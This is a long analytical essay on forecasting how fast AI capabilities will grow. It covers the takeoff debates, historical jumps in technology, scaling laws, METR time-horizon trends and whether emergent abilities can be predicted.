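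Christiano answered the comparison with chimpanzees by pointing out that evolution was hardly selecting them for science or technology, so simple changes that would have made them much better at either could go unused for a long time. Astral Codex Ten compares this to a company that makes excellent products but has forgotten to set up a sales department. Once it sets one up, its sales jump from almost nothing to millions. AI companies, by contrast, are trying to make their systems useful, so he expects them to find such improvements early and use them while the systems are still weak.

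Yudkowsky replied that the lesson of human evolution doesn't depend on what evolution was selecting for. Fairly few genetic changes gave our ancestors a huge range of new abilities, so designs must exist in which a small change adds much general ability. AI developers could come across such a design too. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* adds that human developers have blind spots too and may take a long time to notice a simple but powerful change.

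*Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* argues the opposite. According to the post, AI developers already avoid an inefficiency that slowed evolution, because they spend most of their compute training one large model instead of trying out millions of slightly different designs. If so, AI can no longer make a one-off gain that our ancestors could.

Christiano's argument seems stronger, though not strong enough to rule out a jump. Human evolution proves that small changes can produce a large gain. But it happened once, under very different conditions, so it is weak evidence of how likely the same thing is in AI.

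His other main reply was that crude versions of a technology normally come before good ones, so somebody will have an AI that is mediocre at improving AI before anyone has one that is excellent at it. Yudkowsky accepted that there is always a precursor but denied that its effect must be proportionate. An hour before the Chicago pile went critical, it was almost critical but could not yet sustain a chain reaction. The Wright brothers built prototypes, but not ones that flew 80% slower. No earlier cryptocurrency had 95% of Bitcoin's ideas and a tenth of its transactions. A system with nineteen of twenty necessary insights may therefore achieve very little.

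Christiano replied that he expects large jumps mainly in fields where few people have been trying, because a newcomer with a big budget can then leap ahead. He attributed the sudden progress in the board game Go to a change from single programmers to a large team at DeepMind. He argued that by the time AI approaches human level, any newcomer would be competing with an industry that had spent trillions of dollars on research. Yudkowsky objected that this treats AI like a mature manufacturing industry, in which many small improvements add up, when it might be more like the first aeroplane.

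Christiano and Yudkowsky had trouble finding a prediction that would separate their views, though they later bet on when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Christiano expected poor coding assistants, then slightly better ones, and significant gains in programming speed well before anything drastic. Coding assistants have since improved through many versions, but Yudkowsky had said that he too expected primitive systems of this kind first. His more confident predictions were about what happens after AI has moved well beyond human level. This is a weakness of the threshold argument as a forecast, because if an unseen threshold is compatible with both smooth and jumpy progress before it, evidence from that earlier period can hardly count against the argument.

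### How often technologies have jumped

AI Impacts looked in the history of technology for a base rate of sudden jumps. *Discontinuous progress investigation*, a page begun in 2015 and last substantially updated in 2020, covers 38 trends, from the height of buildings to the strength of chess programs. The researchers looked for inventions that might have caused jumps and asked for suggestions, paying bounties of $50 to $500 for good ones, according to Discover magazine. Because this selection favored trends that jumped, the results are a loose upper bound on how often similar trends jump.

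The researchers used Grace's measure, years of progress at the old rate, and subtracted the time since the previous record. A gain that would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five therefore counted as a 95-year jump. They called a jump moderate if it was 10 to 100 years and large if it was more than 100.

In *Discontinuous progress in history*, Grace (2020) reported ten events that caused large jumps clearly outside the earlier trend:

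- the Pyramid of Djoser
- the steamship *Great Eastern*
- the first transatlantic telegraph cable
- the second transatlantic telegraph cable
- the first non-stop transatlantic flight
- the George Washington Bridge
- nuclear weapons
- the Paris Gun, a German artillery piece of the First World War
- the first intercontinental missile
- a superconductor that worked at a much higher temperature than earlier ones

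Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, contained at least one such jump. The average trend had about 0.001 large, clear jumps a year, which makes the chance of one in any given decade about 1%. But large, clear jumps also accounted for about 14% of all the progress in an average trend. So 1% is the starting estimate for whether AI will make a large jump in the next ten years, while 14% is the starting estimate for whether AI will pass human level during such a jump, because a jump produces a lot of progress in little time.

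Neither figure transfers easily to AI. AI Impacts found no jump of even ten years in chess programs between 1984 and 2018, or in image recognition when the program AlexNet won a 2012 contest. But these are only two measures, and the earlier trend in image recognition covered just two years. The cut-off also matters more in a fast-moving field, because a sudden gain worth three years of recent AI progress could be very disruptive but would be too small to appear in the study. The size of a jump depends on the curve that the analyst draws through the earlier data. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of its time if ship sizes were growing exponentially, but only 11 to 13 years ahead on a curve that allows for accelerating growth.

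The pattern of the jumps gives some support to Christiano. Sixteen of the trends tracked a single feature of a product, such as a ship's size, and these averaged 4.6 jumps each, counting small and doubtful ones, while the other 22 averaged 0.7. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of trend in energy per kilogram, but it isn't clear that they made explosions any cheaper. Jumps seem rarer in the measures closest to what people want, though Grace had not tested directly whether more effort makes a trend smoother.

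Other findings favour the threshold argument. Aeroplanes had been getting faster and flying further for years before 1919, but this did not affect the record for the fastest Atlantic crossing until one could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. That plane crossed at about four times the speed of the fastest liners. Jumps also tended to come with lasting changes in the rate of progress. In 14 of the 15 trends where the rate changed sharply, at least one change coincided with a jump, so the trend before a jump may be a bad guide to progress after it.

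The intercontinental missile is an example of a jump of this kind that could have been forecast. An unpowered missile can cross the Atlantic only if it starts at roughly 7,000 knots, many times the speed of any aircraft of the 1950s. Grace points out that anyone who followed the steady improvement of rockets could have predicted that delivery speeds would leap once rockets reached the required speed. That forecast required knowing both the trend and the threshold. AI has many trends to follow, but nobody has an equation that gives the threshold.

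### Grace's list of reasons

A low base rate would matter less if AI had a special tendency to jump. AI Impacts' page on AGI lists eleven reasons to think it does, each with a reply.

| Reason to expect a jump | AI Impacts' reply |
|---|---|
| Small biological changes took humans far beyond other apes | Evolution wasn't selecting for what humans turned out to be good at |
| Modestly larger brains seem to bring large gains | If extra hardware pays so well, developers will already be using a lot of it |
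| Better AI helps to build still better AI | Feedback loops are common but rarely run fast or far enough to dominate |
| Intelligence may rest on one simple idea | People have found many simple ideas, and jumps are still rare |
| Copies of a finished system are cheap | So are copies of all software, and they usually replace something only slightly worse |
| Training takes far more compute than running, so developers could run huge numbers of systems at once | These too would replace slightly worse systems |
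| The first AGI could start at a high level in some wholly new ability | An important ability would also show up in broader measures with a longer history |
| AlphaZero, a program that learned several board games, may have been a jump | AI Impacts had not checked, and one case would say little about others |
| An AI that matches humans at its weakest skill will far exceed them at others | People can often combine the machine's strengths with their own before then |
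| Smooth technical progress can make a sudden difference to value | Developers will spend more to reach a valuable threshold, which uses up much of the gain |
| AI slightly better than humans could suddenly displace them | Humans vary in skill, and AI will overtake them at different times in different tasks |

AI Impacts found none of the eleven arguments convincing but considered the question open. Grace (2018) introduced the list in *Will AI see sudden progress?* and wrote that she was "probably missing things", because many people who had studied the subject disagreed with her. Several of the replies to the arguments also assume that jumps are very rare. Grace's later count weakens those replies, and in 2020 she wrote that large jumps were more common than she had previously thought.

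The reply about value explains why progress should be smooth in the things people care about. AI Impacts gives the example of a gun that becomes a hundred times more useful once its bullets travel at 500 metres a second. Manufacturers would spend up to almost a hundred times as much to make such a gun, so buyers would get a much better gun at a much higher price, and value for money would hardly jump. But this works only if manufacturers know about the threshold. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that nobody knows where AI's thresholds lie, a company could cross one during a routine improvement, without spending anything extra to reach it.

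## The argument that trends already show the broad shape

Forecasting from trends works only if many discoveries add up to a regular rate of progress, even though each one comes as a surprise. We can test this idea on older technologies because we already know how they turned out.

### Forecasting costs without foreseeing inventions

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, collected cost records for 66 products, including transistors, solar panels, beer and many industrial chemicals, and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. They started from Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, and generalised it to any cost that falls by a roughly constant percentage each year. Their model is a random walk with drift:

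*yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ*

Here *yₜ* is the logarithm of the cost in year *t*, *μ* is the average yearly change (the drift), and *nₜ* is that year's random shock.

This model is a random walk, so shocks to the cost are permanent. After an unusually good year, progress continues from the new, lower cost. The forecast therefore starts from the latest cost and adds the average yearly change for each year ahead. If you instead fit Moore's law by drawing a straight line through the data, you treat a good year as a temporary departure and expect the cost to return to the line.

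It can go wrong because shocks pile up, and also because the forecaster has only estimated the drift, from some number *m* of past yearly changes. Farmer and Lafond derived the expected squared error for a forecast *τ* years ahead, in units of the variance of the shocks:

*(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)*

In the last bracket, the *τ* term comes from the shocks and the *τ²/m* term comes from the error in the drift. The error in the drift contributes more than the shocks once the forecast period is longer than the historical record.

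Transistors are an example. Their cost fell by about 39% a year on average (a drift of −0.50), and the shocks had a standard deviation of 0.24. A forecaster who had only five yearly changes to go on, but estimated the drift correctly, would have predicted a 148-fold fall over the next ten years, with a typical error of about sixfold in either direction. A fall of 23-fold or 950-fold would therefore have been unremarkable. Because the cost was falling so fast, an error of that size amounts to being wrong by less than four years about when transistors would reach a given price.

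Farmer and Lafond tested the model by making forecasts from each past year without using later data. Basing each forecast on five yearly changes, they made 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years ahead. Once they allowed for the tendency of good years to follow good years, the errors grew with the forecast horizon about as the model implied. After rescaling, the errors for very different technologies also followed the same distribution. The trend changed in some of the records, but these changes were neither large nor common enough to make the forecasts useless. By contrast, experts' forecasts of the cost of nuclear power in the United States were too low by a factor of about three for several decades.

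The test was somewhat easier than real forecasting. Farmer and Lafond used each product's whole record to decide whether its cost had fallen, and dropped the 13 whose cost had not, including crude oil and nuclear electricity. A forecaster in the past would not have known which ones to drop. Farmer and Lafond also found that the fastest-improving technologies had the largest shocks, which is a reason for caution in forecasting AI.

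Wright's law tracks what drives the progress, instead of just the passage of time, by relating a product's cost to how much of it manufacturers have ever made. A follow-up study, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), found that Wright's law forecast only slightly better than Moore's, and that the two usually missed in the same direction.

### What scaling laws predict

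AI has a more direct link between inputs and results. A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's prediction error to its size, data or compute. The best-known version comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), in which Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models of different sizes:

*L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ*

- *L* is the model's average error when it predicts text it has not seen.
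- *N* is the number of parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts.
- *D* is the amount of training text, counted in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.
- *E* is the error that would remain with unlimited parameters and text, because nobody can fully predict what a writer will put next.
- *A*, *B*, *α* and *β* are constants that the researchers estimate from the trained models.

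Hoffmann's team estimated *E* at 1.69, *A* at 406, *B* at 411, *α* at 0.34 and *β* at 0.28. With these values, the formula predicts an error of about 1.94 for a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens of text. Using ten times as many parameters and ten times as much text, which takes about a hundred times the compute, reduces the error to about 1.81. The geometric mean of the probability that the model gives to the correct next token then rises from roughly 14% to 16%. The gains shrink in a regular way as models grow.

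The team used its results to choose the size of a new model, Chinchilla, which outperformed a model four times as large that had used the same compute. So developers can use such a formula to turn a spending plan into a forecast before they train anything. (Researchers at Epoch AI, an institute that tracks AI progress, later refitted some of the data and got rather different constants.)

But a scaling law holds only for a given way of training, and training methods keep improving. Epoch AI estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year. A low prediction error also doesn't correspond directly to particular abilities, such as writing software, so forecasters need to measure those separately.

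### Two measures of ability

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures the length of the tasks they can complete. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), its researchers timed people with the right expertise on a range of software and reasoning tasks, then gave the same tasks to AI models. They fit a curve relating each model's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve passes 50%. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time at tasks that take an expert two hours, though it may finish them much sooner.

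On the larger set of tasks that METR (2026) released in January 2026, the time horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019. The doubling time was 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) covers more kinds of work. Any single benchmark is informative for only a short time, because early models score near zero on it and later ones near 100%. Epoch therefore combined dozens of benchmarks to compare models that were never tested on the same ones, estimating a difficulty for each benchmark and one capability score for each model. The units are arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) set at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150.

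Epoch AI found that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards, with a similar acceleration in METR's data. Its later figures show a steady rise of 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. Models without this feature have improved by only 6 points a year.

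This history supports the trend argument but also shows its main weakness. Someone who had extrapolated from the scores up to early 2024 would have missed the acceleration, because it came with a new method. Since then, though, the best score has stayed close to a new, steeper line, much as the technologies Farmer and Lafond studied mostly remained predictable despite occasional breaks.

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects that no measure of AI ability has units of constant size. A degree Celsius is the same size anywhere on the thermometer, but nobody knows whether going from 130 to 140 on the ECI is as large an improvement as going from 140 to 150. The objection is correct, and it explains how the same models can improve in a straight line on the ECI and exponentially on METR's measure. Neither chart alone can therefore establish that AI is "improving exponentially". The objection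 matters less for forecasting when models will complete tasks of a given length, because that forecast needs only the task-length scale.

### One shape, several dates

Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at about 12 hours. Forecasts from that point differ greatly depending on which of the three doubling times is used.

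| Trend since | Doubling time | Horizon in February 2028 | Horizon reaches 2,000 hours (about one working year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | about 160 hours | early 2030 |
| 2023 | 131 days | about 570 hours | autumn 2028 |
| 2024 | 89 days | about 3,500 hours | late 2027 |

All three forecasts have the same shape, a steady doubling. But by February 2028, on the slowest trend, models would be doing tasks that take a person four working weeks, and on the fastest, tasks that take almost two working years.

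A forecaster needs a view about why progress sped up, because the trend to use can't be chosen on statistics alone. A longer record gives a better estimate of the drift if the drift has stayed the same, but older data are misleading if it has changed.

*METR Time Horizons*, a LessWrong post on the January figures, argues that the recent pace is probably temporary. It attributes much of the speed-up to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. Reinforcement learning used to take a small share of companies' compute, so they could expand it very quickly, but they can't keep doing so for long once it takes a large share. The post forecasts a return to the older pace in 2026 or 2027. Even then, two years of doubling every three and a half months instead of every seven would leave horizons about ten times longer than they would have been,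 and that gain would last, as it does in Farmer and Lafond's model.

Progress could speed up further if AI does more of the research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines whether this has begun.

Cotra, who works at METR, had to choose between the trends when she made her forecast in January 2026. The longest measured horizon was then about five hours, and the older trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. She raised her median forecast to 24 hours in case the faster trend was real, with an 80th percentile of 40 hours. Less than two months later, the result for Opus 4.6 convinced her that her forecast was much too conservative.

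The estimate for Opus 4.6 is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is more than three and a half doublings above the bottom, so uncertainty about the starting point alone spreads the forecast dates over almost a year at the fastest pace and almost two years at the slowest.

The slope is more certain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3. If an error of that size applied equally to all models, it would move every date in the table by three and a half to eight months. The analysis could not rule out that METR had used more skilled people for the harder tasks, which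 would also affect the slope.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) gives another reason to be careful with the slope. In data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, tasks that took people anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Part of the past growth thus took relatively little improvement in the models, because they were passing through the 2-to-30-minute range.

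The required success rate matters too. A commenter on the LessWrong post pointed out that horizons at 80% success rose quickly for a while and then seemed to return to their earlier, slower pace.

More recent evidence suggests that the trends continue, but not equally for all kinds of work. In November 2026, METR published another update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), which used longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse at tasks that required judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, its staff found none of the tests useful.

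Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that extrapolations from METR's chart greatly overstate what AI can do in real work. He relies partly on figures from OpenAI, which uses agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on a computer) for some of its research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the agents succeeded at 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and at 35% of those that would take four to eight. This is far short of the 12-hour horizon that METR had measured in February.

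But OpenAI's figures also show rapid growth. In March the agents succeeded at only 23% of the two-to-four-hour tasks. By October they did better than that on tasks twice as long, so the task length they could handle at a given success rate had more than doubled in seven months, if the mix of tasks had not changed much. Naam gets a much slower rate for June to October by requiring 80% success. He is right that the benchmark overstates the length of task agents can complete in real work. The growth rate is harder to judge from a few months of one company's estimates, and the slower pace at 80% fits the pattern in METR's own data.

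### Slow takeoff as fast change

*Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) uses economic output to measure how much AI changes the world, which task lengths don't show. It counts a takeoff as slow if output doubles over a four-year period before it first doubles within one year. World output now grows by about 3% a year, which doubles it in roughly 23 years. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year takes 100%. If output grew by 12%, 18%, 24% and 30% in successive years, it would more than double, and the takeoff would count as slow even though it would seem fast to people living through it.

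Christiano argued, under the heading "Slower takeoff means faster progress", that a belief in slow takeoff is a reason to expect big changes sooner. If two people agree on the year in which superintelligence will arrive, the one who expects a slow takeoff must think that powerful AI will be in wide use for years before then, while the other expects a fairly normal world until shortly before that date.

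Such a takeoff could take only a few years. Tom Davidson, a researcher whose model Astral Codex Ten describes, expected AI to take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of all jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them.

On the faster trends in the table, AI's measured abilities could improve without any jumps and the takeoff could still be fast by Christiano's test, because weaker systems would have too little time to transform the economy. Suppose superintelligence arrives at the end of 2028 and output then starts to double every year. For the takeoff to count as slow, output would have to double between the end of 2024 and the end of 2028. If it grew by 3% in each of the first two years, it would have to grow by about 37% in each of the next two.

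The revenue of AI companies may give an early sign of such a transformation, but it is easy to misread. Todd (2026) finds in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of leading companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of 8-fold in 2026. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold, and growth in the total sped up because Anthropic became a larger part of it. Combined revenue growth can therefore accelerate even when each company grows at a steady rate, and this acceleration will end once the faster-growing company makes up most of the total.

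### Hanson's growth modes

A forecaster can also start from the whole history of economic growth. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (2000) fitted two million years of world output as three periods of steady exponential growth, which he called hunting, farming and industry. Output increased by a factor of a few hundred during each period, and grew about a hundred times faster in each than in the one before.

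If the pattern continued, a fourth mode would follow. In *Long-Run Growth Trends*, an email about an early version of the work, Hanson (1998) put the economy's current doubling time at 15 years. In a mode a hundred times faster, the economy would double every 55 days. Growing a few hundredfold takes eight or nine doublings, or 120 to 135 years at the present rate, and Hanson estimated that the current mode was about a century old in 1998. He expected that a faster mode might begin within 50 years or so.

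This forecast is much more dramatic than Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff, although it comes from a longer record. But the record contains only two changes of mode, and Hanson wrote that it only "weakly" suggested a third. His email gave a range for the new doubling time of one month to four years, so the same approach is compatible with a takeoff that Christiano would call slow. The later paper placed the change "within the next century". A reader of Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, complained that this was not much of a prediction and preferred another of his papers, in which an economic model with machine intelligence gives a doubling time of 18 months.

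The blog Cold Takes points out that the same history might instead reflect one continuous acceleration. The forecast would then be for growth to speed up gradually, rather than stay steady for a century before moving to a new rate. Estimates of ancient output are too rough to decide between the two descriptions with much confidence.

### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, also reason from the past but reach a very different forecast. They expect AI to change the world profoundly over decades, as electricity and the internet did. They call AI "normal" because they think people and institutions will determine its pace and remain in control, not because they think it is unimportant.

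*AI as Normal Technology* separates four stages that forecasts of AI often merge: invention, product development, early adoption and adaptation. Narayanan's slides of the same title give an example of each. A language model is an invention, and a code editor built around it is a product. Individuals who use it to make simple apps are early adopters. A world in which everyone has highly personalised software would require adaptation, with people changing how they live and work. Benchmarks measure progress in invention, while most of the economic effect comes with adaptation.

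Each later stage has its own speed limit, which better models do not remove. Factories gained little from electricity while they only replaced a steam engine with an electric motor, and owners took decades to learn to rearrange the whole building around electric power. Hospitals, courts and power companies adopt new methods slowly because mistakes can kill people or break the law. Much of the knowledge a job requires is also not written down, so AI would have to learn it through experience in real organisations, at the pace those organisations work.

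Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that superintelligence is a useful idea. They don't think intelligence is a single scale on which a machine could be far above us. In their view, the power to change the world is what matters, and people have always increased that power by using tools. They expect people to use AI in the same way.

In a 2024 essay on forecasts of human extinction from AI, they also argued that there are few sound ways to estimate a probability. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car accident from a reference class, a large set of similar past cases. An astronomer can estimate the risk of an asteroid impact from well-tested physics. There are no similar past cases of extinction caused by AI, and no established theory of it, so they considered the published probabilities guesses. The same reasoning applies to the arrival of superintelligence, which has never happened.

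The reasoning is sound as far as it goes, but it also counts against their own forecast. Their prediction that AI will take decades to spread depends on putting it in the same reference class as electricity. *AI is Not Normal Technology* criticizes the essay for inferring that AI is continuous with past technologies from the claim that its effects arrive gradually. The effects could arrive gradually at first and still turn out to be unlike anything before.

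*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, disputes that advanced AI will spread slowly and that strict speed limits exist. The history of electricity is good evidence about technologies that people must learn to use, but weaker evidence about a system that could learn a job by itself, because such a system would do some of the adapting that used to take people decades. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that no such system exists yet, and that many past technologies also seemed exempt from the usual delays until people tried to use them.

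Their account is most convincing about the economy as a whole, where hospitals and regulators largely determine how fast AI is adopted. It applies less well to the companies that build AI, which can use a new model in their own research without waiting for anyone else to adopt it. At OpenAI, the median researcher's daily use of AI agents in October 2026 would have cost $2,400 at the company's public prices, 62% more than in September. This shows that AI can spread within months through the work that matters most for a takeoff, even if it takes decades to spread through the rest of the economy. Heavy use doesn't prove that the research goes much faster, however.

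## Whether new abilities arrive smoothly or abruptly

A combined index can rise steadily while the separate abilities behind it appear at irregular times. Someone who wants to know when AI will be able to break into computer networks or run a research project needs a forecast for that ability, and such forecasts have been much harder to make than forecasts of the index.

Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* that scaling laws predict a model's average error well, but particular skills can appear quite suddenly. Versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got three-digit additions right less than 1% of the time. The 13-billion-parameter version got 8% right, and the 175-billion version got 80% right. There was no GPT-3 version between those two sizes, so we can't tell how steep the rise was. On MMLU,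 a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects where guessing earns 25%, versions of DeepMind's Gopher with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored under 30%, and the 280-billion version scored 60%.

Ganguli and colleagues compare a model's performance on a single task to daily weather, and its average error to a seasonal average. Any one task is a tiny part of what a model learns to predict. Addition problems, for example, make up so little of the training text that a model could go from failing at them to mastering them with hardly any change in its average error.

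An ability can exist before anyone thinks to test for it, so people may notice it long after it arose, whatever the model's size. For example, the makers of the game *AI Dungeon* adapted GPT-3 for fantasy role-play, and players found ways to make it discuss any topic.

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, gave the pattern its usual name. They call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it just by extrapolating from the smaller ones. On a chart, performance stays close to random guessing up to some scale and then climbs well above it. They collected dozens of examples, including these:

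| Ability | Model | Parameters | Training compute (operations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Solving maths word problems better by writing out the steps | LaMDA | 68 billion | 1.3 × 10²³ |
| Adding and subtracting four- and five-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Answering questions truthfully (TruthfulQA) | Gopher | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
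| Judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

The scale at which an ability appears also depends on how developers train the model. Google's LaMDA needed 68 billion parameters for arithmetic that GPT-3 could do with 13 billion.

In the last example, experts misjudged why a model failed. The largest GPT-3 did no better than chance on the word-meaning test, and its developers suspected that its architecture or training objective was the cause. They suggested training a model of similar size that used the text on both sides of a word. Google's PaLM later scored well above chance without that redesign, using about eight times as much compute as GPT-3.

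Some techniques are emergent in the same sense. Getting a model to write out intermediate steps before its answer helped only models trained with about 10²³ operations or more. Training on written instructions made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at new tasks, but improved much larger ones. A researcher who tried either technique on a small model would have had good reason to give it up, yet today's reasoning models rely on writing out intermediate steps. So emergence can make it hard to foresee which techniques will work, as well as when a particular ability will appear.

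### How the choice of measure can create a jump

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that many of these jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. Many benchmarks give credit only if every token of an answer is right. If a model gets each token right with probability *p*, and its errors are independent, it gets a whole answer of *L* tokens right with probability *pᴸ*.

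Suppose an answer has ten tokens. A model with a per-token accuracy of 0.80 gets all ten right 11% of the time, one with 0.90 does so 35% of the time, and one with 0.99 does so 90% of the time. The score rises sharply even though per-token accuracy improves gradually. If the answer had only one token, the same models would score 80%, 90% and 99%, and the ability would not seem emergent.

Small tests exaggerate the effect. A model that gets one answer in a thousand right has about a 90% chance of scoring zero on a test of 100 questions, so it looks as if it has no ability.

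Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation in several ways. They had GPT-3 models multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. The jump disappeared when they scored each answer by its number of wrong tokens rather than by whether it was entirely correct. When they kept the strict scoring but used many more questions, even the smallest models did better than chance. They also examined claimed emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. Over 92% of these abilities appeared under only two of the benchmark's 39 preferred measures, both of which give full credit or none. Finally, they created jumps in small image-recognition networks by counting a success only when the network classified several images in a row correctly.

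This is strong evidence about arithmetic and other tasks with long answers. Schaeffer and colleagues claimed only that some reported emergent abilities were probably an effect of the measurement, not that language models have none. Wei and colleagues had already found that small models' prediction error improved on six BIG-Bench tasks while their scores stayed flat, but this did not let them predict when the scores would start to rise.

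Even with a better measure, new abilities can still come as a surprise in practice, because many important tasks are all or nothing. A program with one wrong line may not run, and a payment with one wrong digit in the account number won't reach the right person. Someone who wants to know whether a model can write working software should care about the strict score, even though it jumps.

The smooth measure helps if a forecaster knows which one to follow and what level the task requires. But long tasks demand great precision. On a task of 1,000 steps that all have to be right, an error rate of 1% per step gives a success rate of about 0.004%. An error rate of 0.1% gives 37%, and 0.01% gives 90%. A forecast of the error rate that was wrong by a factor of ten could therefore miss the difference between a useless system and a fairly reliable one. (Real systems can sometimes notice and correct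 their mistakes, so the formula is probably too pessimistic about long tasks.)

Some jumps remain under continuous measures. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found jumps on MMLU and a test of common sense even when they measured the probability of the correct answer instead of counting right answers. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports simultaneous jumps in several continuous measures, including the length of the words the models produced.

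*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) objects to one of the substitute metrics Schaeffer and colleagues used, the Brier score. Suppose each question has four options, equally likely to be correct. A model that always puts all its probability on the first option gets an average Brier score of 1.5, while one that gives each option 25% gets 0.75, which is much better. Neither model knows anything about the questions. A smooth improvement in the Brier score can therefore come from a model becoming less overconfident, and the ability to pick the right option may still arrive abruptly later.

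Schaeffer's explanation thus probably accounts for many of the best-known jumps, but not for all of them.

### Forecasting abilities from smaller models

OpenAI tried to forecast an ability before training its next large model. According to *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company predicted how often GPT-4 would write correct Python functions on a subset of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, using models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. It did this by averaging the logarithm of the success rate across problems, which followed a power law:

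*−average of log(success rate) = α × C⁻ᵏ*

Here *C* is compute, and *α* and *k* are constants estimated from the smaller models. Suppose that every tenfold increase in compute halves the left-hand side. A success rate of 1% on a typical problem then rises to 10%, 32% and 56% with successive tenfold increases. The success rate seems to rise abruptly, even though the left-hand side shrinks by the same factor each time.

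The forecast succeeded, though OpenAI made it for a chosen subset of one benchmark and reported the result itself. The smaller models also already had the ability in question to some degree.

*Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) tested how far ahead such forecasts work. It used only models trained with less compute to predict how often Pythia-12B, an open model with 12 billion parameters, would succeed on a benchmark. The forecasts were useful as long as some of those models had at least about a hundredth of Pythia-12B's compute. Without such models, the errors grew and the estimates of the constants became unreliable. The test covered one model family and one benchmark, so neither a hundredfold gap in compute nor OpenAI's thousandfold gap is a general limit.

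Snell and colleagues took on the harder problem of predicting an ability while every available model still performs at chance. They found that fine-tuning a model, which means training it further on examples of a particular task, makes it start to succeed at that task at an earlier stage of its general training, and that more examples move this point earlier still. So they fine-tuned models on different numbers of examples, fitted a curve to the points at which success began, and extended the curve back to the few examples that fit in an ordinary prompt to predict the point at which a model would succeed without fine-tuning.

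They fitted the curve using only models with 3 billion parameters and checked it against models with 7 and 13 billion, on four benchmarks. Each prediction fell within 0.1 of the true point, measured in prediction error. That tolerance is fairly loose, because by the scaling law that Hoffmann's team fitted, a model of about this size needs roughly four times as much compute to reduce its error by 0.08. However, many of the predictions were much closer.

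The method could predict success on MMLU from models trained with 4.3 times less compute than the first model to succeed. The figure was 3.9 for school mathematics, 2.3 for judging whether sentences are grammatical and 1.9 for common-sense questions. With training compute growing about fourfold a year, these leads give between six months and a year of warning. A thousandfold lead would give about five years. Better training methods would shorten these times. Snell and colleagues also warn that their predictions may not transfer to models with a different design.

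They also predicted that a version of Meta's LLaMA 2 would begin to succeed on APPS, a set of hard programming problems, at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. All three existing sizes, the largest of which had 70 billion parameters, scored close to zero. Nobody could check the prediction, because that would require a much larger model trained on the same data.

### Looking inside the training run

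*Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) objects to calling these jumps emergence. In other sciences, emergence means that a system has become organised in such a way that a much simpler description predicts its behaviour. Engineers use such a description to predict how water will flow. Emergence in this sense need not be sudden, and the paper would not count a jump in a program's performance as emergence if it came from adding the last component.

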